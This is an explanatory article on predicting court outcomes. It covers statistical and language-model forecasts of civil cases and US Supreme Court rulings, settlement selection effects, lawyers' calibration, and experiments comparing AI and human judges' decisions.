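Lera and colleagues tested in two ways whether hard cases become easier to predict as more becomes known about them, and found little sign that they do.

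The researchers first compared the full model with a simpler one that used only basic information, such as the type of case, the kinds of party and the stage of the proceedings. The simpler model was right for 58% of documents, three percentage points fewer than the full one. They then sorted the test documents into fifteen groups by entropy. In the easiest group the two models disagreed on only 3% of documents, and the full model was right in 90% of those disagreements. In the hardest group they disagreed on 45%, and the simpler model was right slightly more often, so the extra detail about the facts, similar cases, judges and lawyers did not improve predictions there.

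Part of this result follows from the researchers' decision to group documents by the full model's entropy. If the extra detail had settled a difficult case, its entropy would have been low and it would have fallen into an easier group. The hardest group consists of cases that remained unclear after the model had used all the detail, which is partly why the detail seems useless there.

The second test followed cases over time. Across all documents, the forecasts became less certain, with average entropy rising from about 0.77 for the earliest filings to about 0.88 for the latest. This happened because the late documents all came from long cases, which were harder to predict from their first filing. When the researchers compared cases with the same final number of documents, the rise disappeared and entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84. Later filings did not make the forecasts any sharper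 on average, which is striking given the years of argument and rulings they covered, though some cases may have become clearer while others became more doubtful.

This could mean that the law itself does not settle some disputes. Suppose a customer sues a supplier for failing to use "reasonable efforts" to deliver on time. Both sides agree on what the supplier did, but earlier rulings give each a good argument. The other possibility is that the law is clear but the decisive fact is missing from the record. For example, the result might depend on a phone call that neither side has described in a filing. The model might give the customer a 40% chance in both situations, and its output would not distinguish them. Lera and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the two explanations, and that doing so would require linking each forecast to the legal question at issue.

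Another, simpler possibility is that the information was in the file but the method lost it. The researchers left out exhibits, the attachments that often contain the contracts, letters and photographs. They cut the middle out of very long documents before the language model read them, and they compressed the text of each file to eight numbers, with another eight for the summaries. A current language model reading the whole file might find more, so the study's figures are best read as a minimum, as Lera and colleagues also describe them.

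### Why the cases that reach judgment are unusual

Long cases are harder to predict partly because easy ones tend to end early. This selection affects almost all research on court outcomes. The classic account is Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains how Priest and Klein's model works and how well it has held up.

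Suppose all negligence claims are placed on a scale of how careless the defendant was, and the plaintiff wins every case above a certain point. Both sides know where that point is but can only estimate where their own case lies. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the point, she puts her chance of winning at 50%. If the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower, the defendant puts her chance at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the two sides would disagree about the facts as much as before, but the plaintiff would put her chance at about 2% and the defendant would put it close to zero.

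In the model, a case goes to trial when

Pp − Pd > (C − S) ÷ J

A case goes to trial when the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic about winning than the defendant thinks is warranted. If $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides together $20,000 more than settling, the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning has to exceed the defendant's by more than 20 points. Otherwise the case settles. The two sides tend to agree about clear cases, so those settle and drop out of the published record, and judges see mostly close ones.

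Priest and Klein are best known for also predicting that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of the cases that go to trial, whatever the law is. Klerman and Lee report that most later models and studies do not support this. The more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up well. In one study they describe, experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including those that had settled. Claims in which a doctor had made an error mostly settled, and 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of claims without an error.

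Selection can also work the other way. Klerman studied private prosecutions in thirteenth-century England, from a period when judges had begun to take jury verdicts even in settled cases. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in unsettled cases and only 37% in settled ones. A study of New York City injury lawyers' records found almost no selection. A researcher who has only judgments can't apply a standard correction, because even the direction of the bias varies.

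If employers usually settle strong claims like the warehouse worker's, the published judgments will contain mostly weaker ones, and a program trained on them will underestimate her chances. Lera and colleagues reduce this problem by including settlements, but their data still omit disputes that never reached a court. Many private settlements also appear in court records only as dismissals, so the researchers had to count them as losses, as the tribunal study did. Recorded settlements made up 34% of their cases, while an earlier study of two federal districts put the true settlement rate at about two-thirds.

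The results also conflict with the simple version of the theory, which predicts that the clearest cases settle most often. Only about a quarter of the documents with the lowest forecast entropy came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to middling entropy, then fell to about a third for the most uncertain forecasts. Uncontested cases could explain the low share at the lowest entropy, since a defendant who never responds to a lawsuit doesn't negotiate a settlement either. Some of the pattern also follows from the definition of entropy, because a maximally uncertain forecast must give settlement a probability of one-third.

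### How well lawyers judge their own cases

The argument for statistical forecasts depends partly on how well lawyers predict the results of their own cases. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months, name the minimum result they would count as a win, and estimate their chance of doing at least that well. The researchers later compared 481 lawyers' estimates with the outcomes. On average, the lawyers had given themselves a 64% chance, and 57% of them reached their goal.

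That gap is small, but it was much larger for extreme estimates. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% gave an average estimate of 81% and succeeded in 63% of cases. Those who put their chances at 45% or lower were too pessimistic, with an average estimate of 27% and a success rate of 48%. Confident lawyers still won more often than doubtful ones, so the estimates were informative, but a client would have done well to move them towards the middle.

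Lawyers with more than ten years of practice were no better calibrated than the rest. Asking lawyers, before they gave an estimate, to list reasons they might fail did not reduce their overconfidence. They may fail to learn partly because they misremember their original goals. When the researchers asked afterwards, without reminding them of the goal, 66% said they had achieved it.

The study lost almost half of the 859 lawyers who completed the first interview, mostly because their trials were postponed. The lawyers also set their own goals, which a settlement could satisfy, so they were not simply predicting a verdict. It would be unfair to compare their 63% with the 95 to 97% achieved by Lera and colleagues' model. The model made high-confidence predictions for one document in twenty, drawn from every kind of case, including uncontested ones. The lawyers chose cases that seemed to be heading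 for trial, which are likely to be closer than average.

Kiser, Asher and McShane, in *Let's Not Make a Deal* (2008), examined 2,054 Californian cases in which the parties had rejected each other's last settlement offers. Gage's summary of the results, in *Making the right decision at mediation* (2009), is that plaintiffs would have done better to accept more than 60% of the time, and defendants less than 25% of the time. The plaintiffs may still have judged their chances well, since someone who refuses $50,000 for a 30% chance of $400,000 has made a reasonable bet but will regret it seven times out of ten. In an earlier study of 656 cases, described by Kiser and colleagues, plaintiffs were wrong more than twice as often as defendants, yet they gained on average by going to trial because the defendants' mistakes were far more expensive.

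### What happens when both sides see a forecast

If two sides disagree mainly because each is too optimistic, showing both the same forecast should help them settle. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, tested this in Mexico City's labour court, where most claimants are dismissed workers. In the first phase, the workers' side put its chance of winning at 79% on average, and the employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%. These total 147%, although only one side can win. A statistical model trained on the court's past cases estimated the workers' chance of winning at 41%.

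The researchers chose cases at random and gave the people at the hearing a one-page forecast of the probability of each outcome and the amount the worker could expect to collect. In the first phase, about 11% of cases with a forecast settled that day, compared with 6% of those without one. A second phase with new cases produced a similar rise, though it fell just short of statistical significance. When the worker attended, the forecast raised settlements by 14 to 16 percentage points. When only the worker's lawyer came, it made almost no difference, even three and a half years later, which suggests that the lawyers did not pass the forecast on. The forecast seems to have closed an information gap between workers and their own lawyers as well as one between the two sides.

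The typical worker also ended up better off. In this court, more than half of the workers who won a judgment collected nothing, because employers hid their assets or went bankrupt. A forecast of only who would win would have left out this risk, which these workers most needed to know about. The experiment is strong evidence that a forecast can change what people do, but the effect may be smaller elsewhere because this court was slow and its claimants were badly informed.

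Lera and colleagues expect similar benefits in the United States, including cheaper funding for people with good claims who cannot afford to sue. They also point out two limits. Forecasts improve most in cases that are already fairly clear, so they help least where the parties are most uncertain. And the most predictable cases include many routine claims that companies bring in bulk against people without lawyers. A debt collector with thousands of past cases can build or buy a forecasting system and use it to decide whom to sue and how little to accept, while the person being sued has only one case and usually no forecast. Lera and colleagues suggest making the tools available to both sides, as the researchers did in Mexico City, but a company that has paid for a forecasting system has little reason to share it.

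## The US Supreme Court: forecasts made before the ruling

The best results for predicting judgments come from the US Supreme Court, which decides about 60 argued cases a year in terms that open in October and usually end by early July. In most cases, the petitioner (the side that lost in a lower court) asks the justices to reverse the ruling, and the other side asks them to affirm it. Both sides file written arguments (briefs), and outside groups often add their own. The nine justices then question the lawyers in public, weeks or months before they rule. This gives forecasters a lot to read before the decision.

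### A model trained on fifteen years of cases

Stiglitz further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model, on the Court's cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms and kept the 2024 term for testing. Other language models first turned the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the oral argument transcript into a structured summary covering the legal stakes and how each justice had questioned each side. The trained model then used this summary to estimate the probability that each justice would vote to reverse.

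The chance that the Court reverses depends on how each justice is likely to vote and on how closely the votes are linked. If each of the nine justices had a 60% chance of voting to reverse, the chance of a majority for reversal would be about 73% if they voted independently and 60% if they always voted together. Stiglitz therefore simulated each case 10,000 times, with partly linked votes, and counted how often a majority voted to reverse.

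He compared the results with those of FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which people predict the justices' votes. He also retrained the older statistical programs built by Ruger's team and Katz's team and ran them on the same term.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| Stiglitz's model, trained without oral argument | 71% | 70% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 76% | about 80% |
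| Katz and colleagues' program | 75% | 68% |
| Ruger and colleagues' program | 72% | 68% |
| Always "reverse" | 73% | 65% |

The older programs did about as well as always answering "reverse", while the new model beat that rule by nine points. It also predicted more winners correctly than the human crowd, even though the players could read press commentary, watch how long the Court was taking and change their forecasts until just before the ruling. The model's forecast was final at the end of oral argument. The players were still better at predicting individual justices' votes, as the experts had been in 2002.

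The league's best players have done better than the crowd's 76%. Josh Blackman, who founded the league in 2009, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, that they have correctly predicted up to 85% of cases. He also thinks the Court has become easier to predict, because its newer members leave fewer votes in doubt.

Stiglitz's model was well calibrated too. When he sorted its vote forecasts into ten probability bands, the predicted chance of reversal differed from the actual share of votes to reverse by about six percentage points on average. He also reports a Brier score of 0.16 for its case forecasts. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Giving every case that term a 73% chance of reversal would have scored about 0.20, so the model's improvement is modest. The general-purpose model that Zhang and colleagues tested scored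 the equivalent of about 0.19 on a different set of recent cases.

The model was right in every case where it was at least 75% confident. Its forecasts formed a rough bell curve around a 65% chance of reversal, which implies about 14 such cases. Its confidence levels would help a client tell the forecasts worth relying on from the many that were little better than a guess.

### What 56 cases can show

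The 82% stands for 46 correct forecasts out of 56. The standard error of a proportion that size is

√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 56) ≈ 0.051

and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, or ten percentage points. The model's accuracy over many similar terms could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 92%, a range that includes both the human crowd and the rule of always answering "reverse".

The model's advantage over the rule of always predicting "reverse" comes entirely from the cases where the two disagreed. Stiglitz's figures imply that there were nine of these among the 56 cases. The model predicted "affirm" in all nine and was right in seven, a net gain of five cases over the rule. If a coin toss had decided each of the nine, the model would have done at least this well about 9% of the time. That is encouraging, but it misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The model's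 lead over the FantasySCOTUS players is about three cases.

The baseline of always picking the petitioner also varies in accuracy from term to term. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, puts the petitioner's long-run success rate at 66% or more, perhaps because the justices gain more from correcting a lower court than from agreeing with it. At 66%, the baseline would be right in about 37 of 56 cases on average, but chance alone could make it 30 or 44 in a single term.

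Most of the model's errors were wrong predictions of reversal. It made this mistake in eight of the 15 cases the Court affirmed, including five of the six in which the justices were unanimous. One of these was *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Court upheld a law aimed at the video app's Chinese ownership. Stiglitz suggests that when the model finds only weak signals in a case, it defaults to predicting reversal, the Court's usual outcome. This makes it a poor guide for a party defending a lower-court victory, because its forecasts would often be too pessimistic.

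The model did best where the justices split along familiar lines. It was right in about 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings, and in 89% of those decided 6–3. In cases decided 7–2, it was right only 60% of the time, and the human players 50%. There were only ten such cases, but they suggest that lopsided votes can be hard to predict. In *Thompson v. United States*, the model wrongly predicted that Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas, who are usually unsympathetic to criminal defendants, would vote to uphold a conviction for making false statements to a federal agency. Both voted to reverse, because the statute covered false statements but not those that were merely misleading.

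Stiglitz also trained a version of the model without the oral argument. It got 40 cases right, one fewer than always answering "reverse". This suggests that the full model's advantage over that baseline in predicting winners came entirely from the justices' questions, not from the briefs or the lower court's ruling. Adding the oral argument raised accuracy on Neil Gorsuch's votes from about 55% to 70%, but hardly changed accuracy on the votes of Alito, Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett.

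Bettors also rely on oral argument. Before the Court heard the challenge to President Trump's tariffs in November 2025, prices on the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi implied a roughly 40% chance that the government would win. That fell to about 25% after the hearing, and the government lost in February 2026. But a forecast that only becomes useful after the hearing comes late for the parties, who have already paid for most of the litigation by then.

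### General-purpose models and memory of past rulings

Training a model takes expertise that most law firms lack, so it matters whether prompting works just as well. Stiglitz reports that Haim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?*, prompted several general-purpose models to predict rulings from the 2023 term. The models got 76% to 82% of cases right, slightly fewer than the human crowd did that term. Without special training, the best of them matched Stiglitz's model.

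The 2023 term ended in the summer of 2024, however, and any model whose training data run later than that may have read the rulings and the news coverage of them. Even patchy recall can raise a score noticeably. Suppose a model would get 70% of cases right by forecasting, but it remembers the result of one case in four. Its score would be

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.70 ≈ 0.78

A reader who saw only the 78% figure would mistake it for skill at prediction. That error would probably be worst for famous cases, because the web contains more about them.

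Researchers often tell the model not to use what it already knows about a case's outcome. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), for example, includes a test in which models predict a justice's answer to the main legal question in a case. The models are instructed not to use information from the actual opinion or outcome, and the profiles of the justices draw only on opinions that predate the case. Restricting the profiles keeps later information out of the input. The instruction is much weaker, because it cannot remove what the model learned in training and it is hard to check whether the model followed it. Zhang and colleagues found little sign that models were recalling Supreme Court outcomes, though their method could have missed such recall.

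Stiglitz's test is cleaner because Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the justices heard the first case of the 2024 term, so it could not have learned the results. The summaries still pose a smaller risk, because if the language models that wrote them were newer than the rulings, their descriptions of what was at stake in a case might reflect how it ended.

Publishing forecasts before the ruling, as Ruger and colleagues did in 2002, means there is no result for a model to recall. It also stops researchers from adjusting a prompt until it fits the known answers, or from reporting only the forecasts that came true. Stiglitz posted live forecasts for the 2025 term on a public research log. *The Economist* ran a public contest, Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, which invited people to compete against language models in forecasting several of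 that term's headline cases. Headline cases are not typical of the Court's work, but the contest gave people and models the same questions before the rulings.

### Four chatbots and the 2025 term

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. The developers had released all four models before the term opened in October 2025, so the original training data could not have included the rulings, though a model with web access might still have found them.

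The models predicted some parts of the decisions with surprising accuracy, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the standard scores overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case.

A hypothetical Supreme Court term shows how accurate a forecast can be when it relies only on the justices' ideological alignment. Republican presidents appointed six of the nine justices and Democratic presidents appointed three. Suppose the six take the conservative side and outvote the three in ten cases, and the Court is unanimous in ten more, five decided for the conservative side and five for the liberal side. A forecaster who always predicts that the six will vote conservative and the three liberal gets all 90 votes right in the divided cases and 45 of 90 in the unanimous ones. The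 forecaster is then right on 75% of the votes and 75% of the cases, without knowing anything about the law or the arguments. Real cases don't divide this neatly, but anyone who reports 75% accuracy on votes as evidence of legal reasoning should first check how well this rule would have done.

A forecaster can fairly use alignment, just as it can use the identity of the accused state when forecasting the Strasbourg court. The source of the accuracy doesn't matter to a business that only wants to know whether a regulation will survive. It does matter to a lawyer who wants to know which argument might win over a particular justice, because the legal reasons in the chatbot's answer may have had little to do with its prediction.

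Alignment also fails as a predictor when justices don't vote with their usual groups. The Court struck down the tariffs 6–3, the same margin as the standard split, but Gorsuch voted against the president and Brett Kavanaugh voted for him. A forecaster who relied on the party of the appointing president would have got several of those votes wrong.

Stillwell and Harrington also found that the models predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow, often technical grounds. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes a similar result for the previous term. A popular AI model, given the briefs from each case, predicted that 21% of the decisions would be unanimous and 42% would be 6–3. In fact, 42% were unanimous and 15% were 6–3.

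One likely reason models predict too many divided rulings is that divided cases attract far more commentary than unanimous ones, so they are overrepresented in the web text used for training. The mistake does limited damage to accuracy, because a model that predicts a 6–3 win for the right side in a unanimous case still gets the winner and six of the nine votes right. It would mislead a lawyer more seriously, by suggesting that three justices can't be persuaded when a narrow argument could win all nine.

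### *Chatrie v. United States*

A case from June 2026 shows how lawyers might use such forecasts. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to provide location data for phones near the bank around the time of the crime. The data led them to Okello Chatrie, who argued that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The trial judge thought it probably did, but admitted the evidence because the officer had relied on the warrant in good faith. Fourteen of the fifteen appeal judges voted to uphold that decision.

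National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a test of three commercial products for lawyers: CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé. Each received the same briefs, part of the case record, the transcript of the oral argument and a long prompt. All three predicted that the Supreme Court would reverse, two of them by 5–4 and one by 7–2. They differed only on how Kavanaugh and Barrett would vote. The organisers published the forecasts on 17 June, before the ruling, to rule out any suspicion that the tools had access to it.

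The Court later ruled 6–3 that the government had carried out a search when it acquired Chatrie's location records, as Feldman reports. All three tools had predicted that a majority would see a constitutional problem with what the police did. On this central question, they did better than the Associated Press, which had reported after the same argument that the justices seemed inclined to allow geofence warrants.

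None of the tools predicted a 6–3 vote, but their forecasts are not directly comparable with that vote. The tools predicted how many justices would vote to reverse, and a justice can find that a search took place and still let the conviction stand, for example because the officer acted in good faith.

The three correct answers are also weaker evidence than they might seem. Chatrie was the petitioner, so always predicting "reverse" would have produced the same forecast. The tools may run on the same or similar language models, in which case their agreement adds little. Each tool ran only once, and the organisers warn that one case cannot establish reliability.

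Another difficulty is that the prompt told each tool both to decide the case as the justices and to predict each justice's vote, which are different tasks. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 language models to vote as voters, legislators and Supreme Court justices. They found that the same model could take strongly liberal positions on one topic and strongly conservative ones on another. If a tool leans towards privacy, asking it to decide the case may bring out that leaning, when the lawyer wanted a forecast of the justices' votes. A better prompt would ask only what the justices will do.

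### Compared with general forecasting contests

AI has improved quickly at forecasting in general. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models scored better than the human crowd but well below superforecasters, people with a long record of accurate predictions. That gap has since nearly closed. Agence France-Presse reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots in Metaculus's own comparison that summer.

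The published Supreme Court tests probably understate what current AI can do. The four models that Stillwell and Harrington used date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also explains that the best forecasting systems usually combine a leading model with a program that guides it through a long process of research. But the *Chatrie* tools had to work through everything, from the facts to a draft opinion, in response to one prompt.

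On the other hand, research may help less with a pending case than with an election or a company's sales, where news keeps arriving until the day of the result. The justices deliberate in private, and little new evidence appears between oral argument and the ruling. There may be a limit to how accurately anyone can forecast rulings from public material, and nobody knows how far above 82% it is.

The 2026 term will allow a better test, because researchers can register forecasts from current models now, before the court rules. The term opened on 5 October with major cases on religion, guns and climate change, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court faces another term jam-packed with controversy* (2026), and most of its rulings should arrive by the summer of 2027. But one more term will add too few cases to measure accuracy precisely. Cutting the margin of error on an accuracy of 82% from ten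 points to three would take about 630 cases, or eleven terms, and both the justices and the models will have changed by then. Forecasting probabilities would help, because they carry more information per case than a plain "affirm" or "reverse".

### From nine known justices to a local tribunal

The warehouse worker's claim from the earlier sections differs from a Supreme Court case in ways that mostly make its outcome harder to forecast. A report that AI predicts 82% of Supreme Court cases therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot can tell her how her claim will end.

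The same nine people hear almost every case at the Supreme Court, and each has left a long public record of votes, opinions and questions. Stiglitz's collection contained about nine thousand votes. According to National Law Review, such detailed information is often unavailable for judges in lower courts. The worker may not even know who her judge will be when she has to decide whether to settle. According to Stiglitz, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. names its judges about two months before the argument, while some other federal appeals courts wait until the morning of the argument.

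The Supreme Court also decides different questions from the tribunal in the worker's case. By the time a dispute reaches the Supreme Court, lower courts have usually settled what happened, and the justices decide what the law means. In the worker's case, the law may be clear, but the tribunal still has to decide whether her manager read the medical report before dismissing her. Knowing how judges have interpreted statutes is little help in predicting whether they will believe the manager.

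She also needs her forecast before the hearing. Stiglitz's model did no better than the simple rule until it had the justices' questions, and she has no similar transcript to paste into a chatbot when the employer makes an offer. She doesn't have briefs or a lower court's reasoned ruling either, both of which the model had even without the argument.

The Supreme Court chooses its cases, and it tends to choose those on which lower courts disagree or the law is unsettled. Stiglitz thinks they are probably the least predictable cases in the legal system. If a model can forecast four out of five of them, it might do better on routine claims governed by clear precedent. The civil lawsuits that Lera and colleagues studied support this only in part, because their model was highly reliable on the few documents where it was very confident but much less reliable overall.

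Stiglitz proposes testing his method next on the federal appeals courts. They decide far more cases than the Supreme Court, and precedent binds their judges more tightly, so researchers could measure accuracy with much smaller margins of error. Appeals courts also work mainly from a written record, which makes them a natural next step but very different from a tribunal that has to decide which witnesses to believe.

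## Experiments in which language models decide the cases themselves

In the *Chatrie* test, three commercial tools were told both to decide the case and to predict the justices' votes. Several research teams have studied the first task separately. They give a language model a case that human judges have already ruled on, in an experiment or in court, and ask who should win. When the model disagrees with the judges, its answer would have been a poor prediction of the ruling.

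### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016), 32 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The briefs dealt with one easily understood point of law. Each judge received one of four versions of the case materials, which differed in whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with an earlier ruling and in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic or unsympathetic. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question.

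These judges' decisions were strongly associated with how sympathetic the defendant was and not with the precedent, although law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

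In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. They then tried to make it behave more like the judges. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the two researchers edited, their attempts included asking GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

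The study of judges split its 31 participants among four versions, or about eight per version, which is too few to rule out a modest effect of the precedent. The precedent was also weak by design, so judges who gave it little weight may have read it correctly. GPT-4o's failure to predict the judges is still striking. The 2016 results were public long before OpenAI trained the model, so its training data may well have included the finding that real judges responded to sympathy in this case.

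### A car accident and two states' laws

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), asked newer models to decide which state's law applied in a car accident case, a more technical problem than the one in their first study. The case came from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide it.

In the case Klerman and Spamann describe, a court in Wyoming or South Dakota had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule that the law of the place where the accident happened governs. Others had to apply a more flexible standard and ask which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which made eight versions. The choice of law affected how much the injured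 person could recover, because in some versions the law seemed to require a cap on damages.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every version, but some other models did not. A reported 52% of the judges, or about 32 of the 61, followed the law. With so few judges, the margin of error is around 12 percentage points either way, but the gap between them and GPT-5 is far too wide to be due to chance.

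Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, and no evidence that sympathy did. According to an earlier version of their abstract, many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. In their summary, which Lutzi (2023) published as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, they report that judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs under both the fixed rule and the flexible standard, and that those who were supposed to apply the standard tended to reach the result the rule would have given.

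GPT-5's perfect score is less impressive than it seems. Klerman and Spamann's paper had been public since 2021, so GPT-5's training data may have included the problem and its solution. The score also counts every departure from the plain reading of the law as an error, although Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who departs from that reading under a flexible standard may be using the discretion the standard allows.

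### A perfect rule-follower as a forecaster

GPT-5 always gave the legally correct answer, so its rulings matched a judge's only when the judge was also correct. As forecasts of those 61 judges' decisions, its rulings would have been right 52% of the time, barely better than choosing between the two states' laws at random.

A much cruder forecaster might have done better. Suppose 90% of judges award full compensation whatever the law says, and the law requires a cap in half of the versions. Then 90% of judges follow the law where there is no cap and 10% follow it where there is one, so the overall rate is

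(0.90 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 50%

Someone who predicted "full compensation" every time, without reading any law, would be right for 90% of the judges. The real judges were surely less uniform than this, but a compliance rate close to 50% is what a habit unrelated to the law would produce.

The 52% would be a misleading estimate for ordinary litigation. Klerman and Spamann designed the versions so that the law favored each outcome equally often, which let them test whether the law affected the decisions. In everyday disputes, the law, a judge's habits and sympathy for one party often favor the same outcome, and a model that applies the law will then predict the ruling well. It will be wrong mainly when these factors conflict, and those are probably the cases people most want to forecast.

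*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, which tested, among other things, whether asking the model for a prediction instead of a decision fixes this problem. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given short descriptions of cases, and their answers were compared with those of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The human participants balanced the legal rule against the justice of the individual case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice.

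The models were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict judicial decisions or to consider how sympathetic a party was, but they were still far more rigid than people. A worker is therefore better off asking a chatbot "What will the tribunal decide?" than "Who is right?", but the chatbot will probably still give too much weight to the rules.

Posner's explanation, given in an April 2026 lecture, is that developers train models on the "official story" of law, meaning the reasons judges publish in their opinions (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). If a judge rules for a defendant out of sympathy but writes ten pages about precedent, a model trained on the opinion learns that precedent decided the case.

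Coverage of the US Supreme Court also discusses the justices' politics, which would fit Stillwell and Harrington's finding that chatbots forecast too many ideological splits. Hardly anyone writes about local tribunal judges, so a model has little to go on except the rules. If this explanation is right, training a model on actual results should help more than rewording a prompt, because results reflect whatever influenced the judge. Stiglitz's model learned from votes in this way, but nobody seems to have tried this on the two experimental cases, and 61 judges would be too few to train on.

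The models' consistency also causes a problem for forecasting. Katz and Zamir found much less variation in the models' answers than in people's. If half of all judges would rule one way and half the other, the correct forecast is a 50% chance for each side, but a model that applies the rule will name the same winner every time. Asking it ten times doesn't help, because the model's consistency doesn't measure how much judges would disagree.

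### Judges' departures as error or as discretion

Whether GPT-5 was a better judge than the 61 humans depends on why the humans departed from the law. If they did so through error or prejudice, a model that avoids those departures would treat people more equally, but if they were exercising good judgment, the model lacks something that judges need.

Other experiments support the less flattering explanation. Researchers writing in The Volokh Conspiracy describe asking judges to rule on a challenge to a city jail's policy of strip-searching every new inmate. Judges were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime, although they knew the ruling would apply to all inmates. In another experiment, judges were more willing to admit evidence of drug possession when the police had found heroin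 and a contact list for a high school than when they had found two marijuana cigarettes. The legal question was the same in both versions. The strip-search result is hard to defend as justice tailored to the individual, because sympathy for one plaintiff affected a ruling that applied to every inmate.

The case for discretion starts with Posner and Saran's observation that GPT-4o's rulings resembled those of law students, whom few people would want as judges. If experienced judges are better at the job, knowing when to depart from a rule may be part of what they have learned. Rules are written in advance, and some produce results that the people who wrote them would not have wanted. Suppose an employer's handbook gives the warehouse worker five days to appeal against her dismissal, and she misses the deadline because she is in hospital. A judge who holds the delay against her has followed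 the handbook, but most people would think the judge had misunderstood the purpose of the deadline.

The comparison with students is weaker than it appears, because students differ from judges in recent practice as well as wisdom. They have just spent years applying doctrine to invented facts, which is very close to the task in the experiment. Judges could do worse at that task because they are out of practice, and still be much better at running a trial or assessing a witness.

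The choice-of-law results also fit poorly with the idea of wise discretion. Sympathy had no detectable effect there, so the judges were not showing mercy to a deserving party. They also tended to fall back on the fixed rule's result under the flexible standard, where one would expect them to use discretion most. Even under seemingly clear rules, their decisions were less predictable than Klerman and Spamann expected. Some judges may have believed that an injured person should receive full compensation. Others probably misapplied an unfamiliar doctrine in the 50 minutes they had, and Posner said in his lecture that the judges occasionally made factual or legal errors.

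In the war crimes appeal, discretion more plausibly explains ignoring the weak precedent than responding to the defendant's character. Together, the two experiments seem to contain a good deal of plain error and some departures that a reasonable lawyer could defend. The distinction hardly matters to a forecaster, because even an unjustified ruling binds the parties unless a higher court overturns it.

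Posner doubts that AI will displace judges, even though his experiments found it more faithful to the law. He said that when a case could go either way, he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". His argument is about who should answer for a decision, and it would hold even if the model's rulings were better.

### Different answers to the same question

GPT-5 consistently solved a problem that had an answer Posner and Saran could mark as legally correct. Models are less consistent on questions that divide lawyers. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested models on summaries of American appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. They found that a model could name different winners when asked the identical question more than once.

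More recent models vary in how consistently they decide the same case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked models to decide 15 appeals that had split the judges, giving them only the facts and the legal question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer to a case 97% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 93% of the time, while two of the small models did so a little over 70% of the time.

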